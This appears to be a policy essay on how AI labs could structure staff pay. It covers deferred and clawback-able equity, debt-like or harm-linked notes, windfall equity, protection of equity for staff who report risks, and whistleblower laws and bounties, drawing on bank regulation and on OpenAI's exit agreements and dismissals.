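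The GAO audit looked at three banks that failed in early 2023. From January 2021 to March 2023, their top executives received about $130 million in stock awards and disposed of about $214 million in stock. One bank paid bonuses on the day it failed. Deferral is meant to prevent this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that pay caused the failures. Similar banks that survived paid their executives in much the same way, and all the packages, including those at the failed banks, had some features meant to limit risk. The executives' disposals in early 2023 were also similar to those of a year earlier, which suggests routine selling more than an attempt to sell before the banks failed.

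### Why ordinary vesting is not enough

AI labs already make staff wait for their equity, but it vests as long as they stay, however their work turned out. For example, Financial Express reports that one-twelfth of the restricted stock units in Amodei's 2025 award was due to vest in February 2026 and the rest quarterly until late 2028. Suppose an executive on the same terms approves a model in 2025 that causes serious harm at the end of 2027. Two-thirds of her units have vested by then, and the rest vest on time unless she leaves or loses her job. Amodei's options vested even faster, month by month in the year he received them.

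Ordinary vesting and bank deferral also treat leavers differently. Under ordinary vesting, an executive who resigns because she thinks a launch is reckless usually gives up her unvested pay, while a colleague who stays and approves the launch keeps everything. A bank can let leavers receive their deferred instalments on the original dates, still subject to malus. An AI lab that wanted deferral to track risk would do the same, because otherwise a longer deferral would only make it more expensive to leave in protest.

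Labs can attach other conditions to equity. Anthropic, for example, tied its restricted stock units to a stock market listing, which most individual employees could do little to bring about. It could likewise make part of each new award depend on the absence of a serious safety failure.

No AI lab is publicly known to have a safety-linked malus rule. Anthropic's reported clawback policy covers only financial restatements, and US exchanges have required every listed company to have that kind of policy for its executives since 2023. OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish its award agreements, so it could have a broader term that outsiders don't know about. But a lab with a safety-linked rule would have good reason to publicize it.

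### What a lab could adopt

Suppose a lab awards the executive in charge of a launch $1.5 million in equity for 2027, which is about OpenAI's average per worker. Following the bank rules for large awards, it defers 60%, or $900,000. The lab would treat the people who test the model and advise on the launch as control staff, and give them mostly fixed pay, in cash, that does not depend on the launch.

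Bank regulators could measure how long past failures took to surface, but AI labs have far less history to draw on. A lab could start by recording when it made each launch decision and when each serious problem came to light. Until it has that record, deferring pay for five to seven years seems a reasonable starting point. The lab would also do better to release nothing before the third year, as the UK once required, or to hold the whole $900,000 until the end. With equal instalments over five years, it would have paid out $540,000 by the third anniversary.

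The form of the deferred pay matters even more. Bank regulators want much of it in shares, to give bankers a stake in the firm's long-term health. Lab staff already have a very large stake, and deferred shares would still lose value if a warning delayed a launch. The employee in the earlier example has $6 million of equity and would lose 10% of it by reporting a flaw, or 50% if the flaw caused an incident. The table shows how likely an incident would have to be before reporting cost her less, on average, than staying silent. In the second and third rows, the lab defers $3 million of her pay and cancels all of it if there is an incident.

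| Her pay | She still holds her vested shares at the time of the incident | She has already sold them |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million in vested shares | 20% | Reporting never pays |
| $3 million in vested shares, $3 million in deferred shares | 13% | 20% |
| $3 million in vested shares, $3 million in deferred cash | 7% | 10% |

Deferral makes the most difference when harm comes late. An employee who has sold everything loses nothing in an incident, so she has no financial reason to report, however likely it is. If she has $3 million in deferred cash, she has a financial reason to report once the chance of an incident passes 10%. That threshold holds only if the lab always traces the incident to her silence and acts on it. If she thinks it would do so only half the time, the threshold rises to 20%. The threat of forfeiture also works only if no rival replaces what she forfeits. EU banks that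 buy out a recruit's old awards must put deferral and clawback terms on the replacement, but nothing stops an AI lab from replacing forfeited pay with cash on the first day.

Someone also has to decide when to cancel deferred pay. At a bank, the board's remuneration committee decides. It should work closely with the risk committee, and regulators can challenge it. A lab's board has reasons to hesitate. Cancelling an executive's pay over a safety failure effectively means admitting the failure, perhaps while people are suing over it. Anthropic's outside directors have another reason, because they receive part of their pay in its shares.

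Anthropic's prospectus describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. The disinterested trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are well placed to judge when deferred pay should be cut. They could appoint a small panel with the power to freeze vesting, investigate, and cancel awards, including the founders' awards. Any change that shortens the deferral should also need the panel's consent. The company could publish how much deferred pay it cut each year, as banks are expected to do under the Financial Stability Board's standards, so that outsiders could see whether the panel used its power.

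## The case for debt-like pay that makes staff share losses

Malus depends on a finding that a particular person did something wrong, but debt-like pay does not. Everyone who holds it loses the promised sum if the firm fails or a defined harm occurs. The idea comes from a conflict between shareholders and lenders that the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed in 1976.

### Why shareholders can gain from a bad bet

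Suppose a firm owes its lenders $60 million and has to choose between two projects. The safe project leaves it with $100 million. The risky project has an equal chance of leaving it with $180 million or nothing, for an average of $90 million. The safe project is worth more, but the shareholders do better on average with the risky one.

| Average outcome, in $ million | Safe project | Risky project |
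|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | 100 | 90 |
| Shareholders | 40 | 60 |
| Lenders | 60 | 30 |
| Manager with 1% of the shares | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Manager with 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If the risky project succeeds, the shareholders repay the $60 million and keep $120 million. If it fails, they give up the $40 million they could have had from the safe project, and the lenders lose everything they lent. A manager who holds only shares has the same reason to gamble, but one who holds 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt prefers the safe project.

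If lenders expect the firm to gamble, they will ask it to promise them $120 million, because they expect to be repaid only half the time. The shareholders then keep $60 million after a success and nothing after a failure, or $30 million on average. They would have kept $40 million if they could have convinced the lenders that the firm would play safe. Giving the manager some of the debt is one way to convince the lenders, so it can benefit shareholders too.

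This problem is especially bad at banks. Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro's *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (2010) puts debt at about 40% for the average non-financial firm and at least 90% for financial institutions. Many of a bank's lenders are insured depositors, who have little reason to demand higher interest when the bank takes more risk because the government guarantees their deposits.

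### Proposals for bankers' pay

*Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) argues that managers should hold some of their own company's debt. A manager who holds debt recovers more when other lenders do, so she still has a reason to limit the damage once failure looks likely. A bonus for avoiding bankruptcy would be simpler, but as Knowledge at Wharton explains, she would lose all of it whether lenders recovered 80 cents on the dollar or 10. If she holds both shares and debt, the debt automatically becomes most of her stake near bankruptcy, when her shares are worth little and shareholders are most tempted to gamble.

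Equal proportions of each, as in the table, are usually not the best mix. Edmans and Liu found that most firms should lean towards equity because it gives managers more reason to work hard, and their model favours equity especially at young, growing firms. AI labs fit that description fairly well, but the model is designed to find the best pay for the firm's investors and leaves out harm to anyone else.

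The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk (2009) told Congress that bank executives' shares ranked behind several layers of debt. In his example, a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $90 of deposits and $10 of capital. Bondholders supplied $4 of the capital and a holding company supplied $6, of which it had borrowed $2. The holding company's shareholders therefore have only $4 at stake. An executive who owns shares in the holding company gains from every extra dollar the bank makes, but loses nothing more once the bank has lost $4.

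Bebchuk and Spamann (2009) concluded in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* that restricted shares and shareholder votes on pay, the remedies then favoured in Washington, would not address this problem, because shareholders would want more risk than was good for the government. Bebchuk proposed instead that executives be paid a set percentage of the combined value of the common shares, preferred shares and bonds. The insurer AIG did something similar after its bailout, basing 80% of the value of its bonus units on its junior debt and the rest on its stock.

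The Squam Lake Working Group's *Regulation of Executive Compensation in Financial Services* (2010) proposed a cruder tool that needs no market price. Regulators would make large financial firms hold back part of each senior manager's yearly pay, perhaps 20%, as a fixed dollar amount for five years. The manager would lose the money if the firm went bankrupt or needed extraordinary government help, and would not be paid sooner by resigning. At 20%, an executive who earned $1.5 million a year would have $1.5 million at risk after five years.

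Bolton and his co-authors preferred to use a market price. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, and its yearly cost, called the spread, rises when traders think default is more likely. They proposed this formula for an executive's pay:

pay = fixed wage + a × (share price) + b × (benchmark − spread)

Suppose the benchmark is 2% and the bank pays the executive $50,000 for every tenth of a percentage point the spread is below it. She gets $500,000 at a spread of 1% and $100,000 at 1.8%. In the basic model, the bank takes the right amount of risk when b divided by a equals one plus the return it promises its bondholders. Riskier banks promise higher returns, so their executives need a heavier weight on the spread. The bank also doesn't have to wait years to see whether it fails, since the spread moves as soon as traders change their minds about its risk.

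They doubted that shareholders would adopt the formula unprompted. Once the bank has borrowed at a low rate, shareholders gain by quietly rewriting the executive's contract. If depositors are insured, or bondholders are too trusting, the bank can borrow cheaply anyway and shareholders have no reason to restrain the bank. In those cases, only a regulator would insist on the formula.

### What happened when managers held debt

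Many chief executives already hold a kind of debt, because their company owes them pensions and deferred pay that it may be unable to pay if it fails. Sundaram and Yermack's *Pay Me Later* (2007) covered 237 of the Fortune 500 companies from 1996 to 2002. Bolton and colleagues report that firms whose executives held more of this debt were further from default, on a standard measure of how safely a firm's assets exceed what it owes. But a cautious company may both borrow little and offer generous pensions, so the pensions may not have caused the caution.

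Better evidence came in 2007, when US companies first had to disclose these holdings in full. Wei and Yermack (2010), in *Deferred compensation, risk, and company value*, studied how investors in non-financial firms reacted. When a firm revealed that its chief executive held more debt, its bonds rose, its shares fell and its default swaps became cheaper. Investors evidently expected these executives to take less risk and shareholders to lose as a result.

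Bolton and colleagues ran a similar test on 27 banks. Over the two days around disclosure, spreads fell by 2.6% more at banks whose chief executives had an above-median ratio of deferred pay to equity than at the others. This is a small change, equivalent to a spread of 1% dropping to about 0.974%. Pensions had no significant effect of their own, and because the sample was so small, the test did not control for other differences between the banks. Both studies measure what investors believed, which may differ from what the executives went on to do.

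Much of this debt-like pay also exposes executives to less loss than it appears to. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* points out that ordinary company pensions are partly funded and secured, and that executives can sometimes invest deferred pay in shares or withdraw it before retirement. Colonnello, Curatola and Hoang found that inside debt lowered credit spreads only when it was unsecured. According to *Abandon ship*, managers have reason to loosen the link between their deferred pay and the company's stock in bad times, and those who do so take more risk. A lab that copied this pay would have to forbid early withdrawals and keep the money out of any protected fund.

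Two Swiss banks tried something closer to the Squam Lake proposal. *Aligning Incentives at Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (Sanders, 2014) describes "bonus bonds" at UBS that staff would forfeit if the bank's capital ratio fell below 7.5%. Other debt would convert into shares only below 5%, so managers would lose their bonds first and had a reason to raise new capital before the bank was in real danger. Credit Suisse issued comparable awards from 2014, with a trigger of 7%.

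Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 and UBS took it over. Credit Suisse's awards, worth about $400 million, went to zero, while UBS's own awards survived. A few months earlier, Credit Suisse had reported a capital ratio of about 14%, twice the level that would have triggered a write-off. The awards were wiped out because they had another trigger, government support, much like the one the Squam Lake group had wanted. If a lab tied its awards to one narrow measure of danger, that measure could likewise look healthy right up to a disaster. The awards also didn't prevent the gamble that did much to ruin Credit Suisse's reputation. Staff held them in 2021, when the bank lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, the investment firm Archegos.

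### Bankers who could lose their own money

Older banking law put more than bankers' bonuses at risk. Under "double liability", which covered American national banks from the 1860s to the 1930s, a shareholder in a failed bank could lose her investment and also owe up to the face value of her shares. Bankers usually owned shares in the banks they ran, so they could lose their savings if the bank failed.

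*For Richer, for Poorer* (Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, 2021) tests whether this mattered at New England banks from 1867 to 1880. Under the old law, a husband's creditors could claim property his wife had brought to the marriage. States changed this at different times, and couples who married after the change could protect her property. Bankers with this protection ran riskier banks, which borrowed more, were more likely to renew bad loans and break lending rules, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was largest among bankers with relatively wealthy wives, as one would expect if the protected property was the cause.

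*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, a later paper by Felipe Aldunate and colleagues, compares about 4,200 state banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29% more often than banks whose shareholders could owe more than they had invested if the bank failed. This is better evidence than the pension studies because it concerns what banks did, and the differences in liability came from state law. But these shareholders could lose wealth they already had, while a lab employee who forfeits a $1 million award may still have $40 million in shares.

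### Why ordinary debt would miss the harm

Bank failures hurt lenders, so a banker who holds the bank's debt loses money too. An AI model can hurt people who have no financial connection with the lab, and the lab may survive. Suppose the firm in the table is a lab, and its risky project is a launch that is equally likely to leave it with $180 million or $90 million. In the bad case, the model also does $500 million of harm to outsiders, beyond whatever the lab has to pay. The lenders get their $60 million either way. The manager with 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt now expects $1.35 million if she launches and $1 million if she is cautious, so she launches, and outsiders lose $250 million on average.

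Outsiders whom a model might harm have no way to restrain the lab in advance. Lenders can charge more when they expect a gamble, which gives shareholders a reason to limit the manager's freedom to take risks, but these outsiders don't set the terms of the lab's loans. The courts could make the lab pay afterwards, but only up to the value of what it owns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls such a firm "judgment-proof" because it doesn't pay for harm beyond that limit.

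Ordinary debt could even work against safety. If a long pause might bankrupt a lab, staff whose savings depended on its survival would have a reason to oppose the pause. Staff should therefore lose their debt-like pay when harm occurs, but receive it in full if the lab runs out of money because it stopped work on a dangerous model. To make that payment possible, the lab would have to set the money aside beforehand in a trust that its other creditors can't reach.

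### Pay tied to harm instead of default

A lab could give staff a note that pays $3 million in 2033 unless one of its models causes a defined harm first, such as an attack with more than $1 billion in damage. The employee in the earlier example, who held $6 million of equity, lost $600,000 by reporting a flaw. If the lab had paid her entirely in such notes, reporting would cost her nothing and an incident would cost her up to $6 million. The notes would therefore give her a financial reason to report even a small risk, which cash would not. That incentive may be too strong for a risk evaluator, who would lose nothing by blocking a safe launch. The notes suit executives better because they also hold equity, which gives them a financial reason to launch.

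Staff who think harm is likely will want compensation for the risk. A $3 million note is worth about $2.7 million to someone who sees a 10% chance of losing it, before any discount for the wait. If the lab let staff exchange notes for cash, the price they accepted would show how dangerous they thought its models were. After an incident, however, every holder would have a reason to argue that the model was not to blame, so the lab could not let holders settle that question.

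Pay could instead be tied to an insurer's price, as Bolton and colleagues' formula ties it to the price of a default swap. Suppose an insurer charges a lab 2% a year for catastrophe cover, and the lab cuts an executive's deferred pay by $200,000 for each 0.1-point rise in that price. If an evaluator reports a flaw and the price rises to 2.5%, the executive loses $1 million. This gives her a reason to fix flaws, but also to hide them from the insurer. In response, the insurer could inspect the lab and refuse to pay claims if the lab had broken the terms of its policy. Evaluators' pay should not be tied to the price, because they would lose money each time they gave an honest warning.

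The larger difficulty is that the price has to reflect the risk accurately. Even default swaps, which professionals trade constantly, moved late before the financial crisis. At 18 large US institutions, the market value of equity relative to assets began to fall at the end of 2006, but swap spreads on average did not react until the second quarter of 2007. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks catastrophic AI risk needs one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few major developers, and that this is unlikely unless the law requires it. Insurers in other fields have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, and pay linked to such a price would reward executives for taking a risk that nobody had measured properly.

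A staff-funded bond would come closest to double liability. Staff would put some of their own money into a fund, which would pay victims if a model did serious harm and otherwise return the money after several years. If Anthropic's employees had put in 10% of their holdings at the listing price, the fund would have held about $23 billion. The fund should keep the money in government bonds, because shares would lose value just when victims needed the money. Malus doesn't compensate victims, because the lab keeps whatever an employee forfeits, which reduces the other shareholders' losses. Recruits would probably dislike having to pay a deposit, though, and a rival that didn't ask for one would find it easier to hire them.

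### Equity that pays only if AI turns out well

A reader of *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* suggested "windfall equity", which would pay only if the company or the world produced AI that was safely and massively improving people's lives. The choice between "the company" and "the world" matters because staff whose equity pays only if their own lab succeeds still have a reason to race. If any lab's success counts, they lose nothing when a more careful rival succeeds first.

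A similar proposal for companies, the Windfall Clause, would commit AI developers to give away much of any enormous future profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to a model of an AI race in which safety slows a firm down. If the leading firm can see how far ahead it is, its chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by how bad it thinks losing would be, on a scale where 1 is as bad as disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and a score of 0.8 for losing, that chance is 25%. If every firm pledges half its winnings to causes that the firms rate at 0.4 on the same scale, the score for losing drops to 0.5 and the chance rises to 40%. Windfall equity that paid out whoever won might also make staff less anxious to win, though nobody has modelled it for pay.

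Windfall equity also has the defect that debt-like pay was meant to fix, because it is worth nothing whether AI causes a catastrophe or merely disappoints. Suppose a cautious path has a 40% chance of a wonderful outcome and otherwise ends in disappointment, while a fast path has a 50% chance of a wonderful outcome and otherwise ends in disaster. An employee with $1 million of windfall equity expects $400,000 from caution and $500,000 from speed, so she prefers the gamble, like the shareholders in the first example. If she also holds a $1 million note that only a disaster would cancel, she expects $1.4 million from caution and $1 million from speed, so she prefers caution.

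## The case for protecting and paying staff who report risks

Malus and harm-linked notes give staff a reason to report a danger early, but that reason is much weaker if the company can punish a report by taking their equity. In the earlier example, the employee who reported a flaw lost $600,000 because the share price fell. If the lab had also cancelled her equity, she would have lost all $6 million. Protected equity is equity that the company could not cancel, withhold or make unsaleable because of a report. A bounty pays someone whose report leads to a penalty or a confirmed finding. Interest in both grew after OpenAI's treatment of departing staff became public in 2024.

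### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to Vox's first report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

Vox published the documents a few days later. A termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release (a promise not to sue) or lose their vested units. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another refused to sign and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped mentioning cancellation and instead told him he would be excluded from future tender offers, which would have left him with units worth a great deal on paper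 but no obvious way to sell them.

The incorporation papers of the holding company that handled the equity also let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and decide who could take part in each sale. Sam Altman had signed those papers in April 2023. After Vox's first report, he apologised and said that he hadn't known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

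On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company also promised not to enforce the bans on criticism or on recruiting its staff, and said it would drop the criticism ban from its standard exit papers. The exception was mutual agreements, in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers, telling Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it didn't expect this to change.

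OpenAI apparently never carried out the threat, but it didn't need to, because most departing employees signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in the governance division, refused. He later told the New York Times that he had been prepared to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise the "Right to Warn" open letter, which 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. They asked labs to stop banning criticism about risk, to stop using vested equity to punish it, and to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how little the signatories had alleged. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Confidentiality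 agreements may explain the lack of detail, or the signatories may have had nothing worse to report.

According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024), a later complaint to the SEC alleged, among other things, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up any government reward for doing so. Senator Grassley (2024), who later introduced a federal bill on the subject, wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators.

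### Coxon's departure from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. He left after four months with no equity, and told Axios' *Scoop* that staff had to stay six months before any vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which probably made his warning more persuasive.

Protected equity would not have helped him, because he resigned and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, only that he feared it would have to cut corners under pressure to race. A shorter initial wait would have let him keep some of his equity. If it had vested monthly from the first day, he could have left with four months' worth. Someone equally worried but less willing to lose the money would have stayed quiet until November, so a six-month wait can delay a warning as well as make the person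 who gives it lose money. OpenAI has dropped its own six-month wait, for competitive reasons.

Coxon also had some financial interest, because he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and could lose money in an industry-wide slowdown.

### Contract terms that would protect equity

A company can use equity against someone who reports a risk in at least four ways. The OpenAI papers provided for the first two.

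| What the company does | Contract term that would block it |
|---|---|
| Cancels her vested equity, or threatens to unless she signs a release | She keeps vested equity however she leaves, and whatever she signs or refuses to sign |
| Shuts her out of share sales | She can join every sale at the same price, with the same limits and on the same dates as current staff |
| Buys back her shares at a low price | The company can buy only with her consent, or at the price outside investors last paid |
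| Dismisses her before her equity vests | Her equity keeps vesting unless an outside arbitrator finds that the company would have dismissed her anyway |

The third method can be nearly as harsh as cancellation. Suppose she used options to buy shares at $2.91 each, and they are now worth $83. If the company used a right to buy them back at the price she paid, she would lose $80.09 per share.

Dismissal is the hardest form of retaliation to protect against, because staff normally lose unvested equity when they leave for any reason. Suppose an employee has $6 million in equity, of which $1.5 million has vested and the rest will vest in equal parts over three years. If she lost her job, she would lose $4.5 million. Anthropic's three top executives get 12 more months of vesting if the company dismisses them without cause. The same term would let her keep another $1.5 million, but she would still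 lose $3 million. To make reporting safe, a lab would have to let all of her equity vest.

A term that protects the equity of staff who report risks gives anyone who expects to lose their job a reason to file a report. The term could apply only to reports made before the company took its first written step towards dismissal. It should also still let the company cut a reporter's deferred pay for their own misconduct (malus). Otherwise an executive who had hidden test results for a year could protect her deferred pay by reporting them the day before someone else did.

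OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why an outsider should decide such cases. The company said that Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had mishandled sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. OpenAI replied, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' own letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It didn't say publicly what the further breach was. The public can't tell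 who is right, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to report something themselves. An arbitrator could see the evidence in private and rule on the equity without publishing secrets.

Labs might agree to terms like these if enough researchers asked. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how much leverage scarcity gives the best researchers, including over their vesting schedules. Junior staff and contractors have much less bargaining power and would have to rely on the law.

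### What the law protects

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards. If the complaint described OpenAI's agreements accurately, they probably broke the same rule.

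The rule itself gives a dismissed employee no remedy, but a separate part of the Dodd-Frank Act gives employees who were punished for reporting to the SEC a right to reinstatement and double back pay. Both provisions concern securities law, so they apply when a lab lies to investors about its safety tests, but not when it launches a dangerous model after describing the danger honestly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees at AI labs whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This covers a risk evaluator but may not cover an engineer who notices a flaw in a colleague's model. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the Act, or that its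 activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

If a lab punishes an employee after she makes a report protected by SB 53, she has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the lab to stop retaliating and to pay her legal fees. But SB 53 doesn't mention equity. A court order might stop the lab from cancelling her shares, but it would help less if she had already missed a tender offer and the share price had since halved.

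New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section, so staff there must rely on an older provision, section 740 of the state's labour law. It covers all current and former employees and many contractors, and it protects reports of illegal conduct or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Courts can order reinstatement and compensation for lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", which seems broad enough to include equity.

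The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects current and former workers, contractors and shareholders who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported was true. Member states must ensure full compensation for the damage a whistleblower suffers. This requirement is the strongest basis in any of these laws for recovering lost equity. But the directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers in general, and it depends on each country's own legislation. An employee in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it.

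No federal law specifically protects AI staff who report risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The bill provides for reinstatement, double back pay and compensatory damages. It doesn't mention lost equity, but a court could compensate for it under these remedies. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and that it was still pending in November.

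The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley, a Republican, will lose the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Another bill could weaken existing protections for staff. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If it also displaced SB 53's employee protections, staff would need Congress to write new ones.

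### How bounties work, and the evidence for them

Protection can at best leave an employee where she was before she reported, but payment can leave her better off. Under the SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in 2010, someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10 and 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion, including $279 million to one person.

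*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, a larger share than either the SEC or the companies' auditors. In health care, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The government is a major customer in health care, and the False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers.

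The gap suggests that money matters, although health care differs in other ways. For example, a false bill to the government is fairly easy to prove, and a nurse or clerk may have the proof. The study also found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have lost the job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of reporting.

Later studies offer stronger evidence of cause and effect. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied the effects of US appeal court rulings that made False Claims Act rewards easier or harder to obtain. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in a settlement, so the additional cases don't appear to have been mostly worthless. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the SEC programme cut accounting fraud by 12 to 22%. They compared companies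 strongly affected by the new rewards with companies whose staff could already claim rewards under state laws.

All of this evidence concerns fraud, where investigators can usually use records to establish what happened. Whether a model is too dangerous to launch is a matter of judgement on which honest evaluators may disagree, so bounties may work less well at labs than in accounting.

### What bounty would offset $6 million

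If an employee expects to lose $6 million of equity by reporting, the bounty has to be at least $6 million, and more if she isn't sure of getting it. The table shows the penalty a regulator would have to collect for her to break even on average.

| Chance that her report leads to a penalty | Bounty needed | Penalty needed if she gets 30% | Penalty needed if she gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6 million | $20 million | $60 million |
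| 50% | $12 million | $40 million | $120 million |
| 25% | $24 million | $80 million | $240 million |

These figures leave out tax and the years she might wait for the money. Even if a penalty were certain, it would have to reach about $147 million for a 30% award to match the average Anthropic holding of $44 million.

AI safety laws in the US don't provide for bounties to staff who report risks. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A 30% share would therefore be at most $300,000 under SB 53 and $900,000 under the RAISE Act. The EU doesn't pay bounties for such reports either, but it can fine the maker of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. On Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone, that would be about $990 million, and a tenth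 of it would cover almost anyone's losses.

Protected equity makes the problem much smaller. If the lab can't take her shares, she loses only the $600,000 that the delay takes off their value. With a 50% chance of success, she would need a $1.2 million bounty to make up for that, a tenth of what she would need without protection. Protection costs the lab nothing unless it wants to punish someone, so it makes sense to adopt it first and use bounties to cover the remaining loss.

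### False reports, leaks and waiting

Rewards attract some bad reports. The SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims, and it pays only when a case succeeds. A lab would face a subtler problem, because finding flaws is a risk evaluator's job. If each confirmed flaw earned an evaluator $1.2 million on top of her salary, she would have a reason to exaggerate small flaws and to save her findings for the bounty office.

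The SEC largely avoids this by excluding compliance staff and internal auditors from awards, with some exceptions, such as when 120 days have passed since they told the company about a problem. A lab could adopt a similar rule and pay an evaluator only if managers had ignored her internal report, with a much shorter wait when a launch was close.

Leaks are a more serious worry at a lab than at most companies, because a report might contain a method for making a weapon or details that would help someone steal a model. SB 53 deals with this by limiting who can receive a protected report, but its list leaves out outside safety organisations, even though they often have the most relevant expertise. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three OpenAI researchers allegedly shared information with such an organisation. The researchers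 replied that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that board members and top executives knew about their outside contacts.

Their letter also asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this request an early test of the company's intentions. A lab could name two or three organisations in advance, have them sign confidentiality agreements, and treat any report to them as protected. Staff would then know which outside groups they could report to, and the lab would have a stronger case against anyone who sent the same material to a journalist.

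Bounties based on a share of the penalty can reward people for waiting. Suppose an employee gets 20% of any penalty. If she reports a flaw before launch, the penalty is $1 million and she gets $200,000. If she waits and the flaw causes a disaster, the penalty is $100 million and she gets $20 million. Even if she sees only a 10% chance that the disaster will happen and she will still be the first to report it, waiting is worth an average of $2 million to her. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, but it can't pay someone who qualifies less than 10% of the penalty. At that rate, waiting is still worth an average of $1 million.

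A bounty that shrinks with time and doesn't depend on the size of the disaster would solve this, because she would gain nothing from a larger one. A lab could pay $2 million for a confirmed report that arrives within 30 days of the employee learning of the danger, falling to nothing after six months. The full $2 million would also cover her $600,000 loss, on average, if she thought her report had at least a 30% chance of being confirmed.

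### Dangers that break no law

The "Right to Warn" signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it focuses on illegal conduct and the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. SB 53 has narrowed this gap. Large labs must now publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking their own published rules can be a violation. The Act also protects reports of catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken a rule. But a bounty set as a share of the penalty pays nothing when there is no violation to penalize. An employee who discovers a new kind of danger that no framework covers would therefore get no such bounty, even though that report may be the most valuable.

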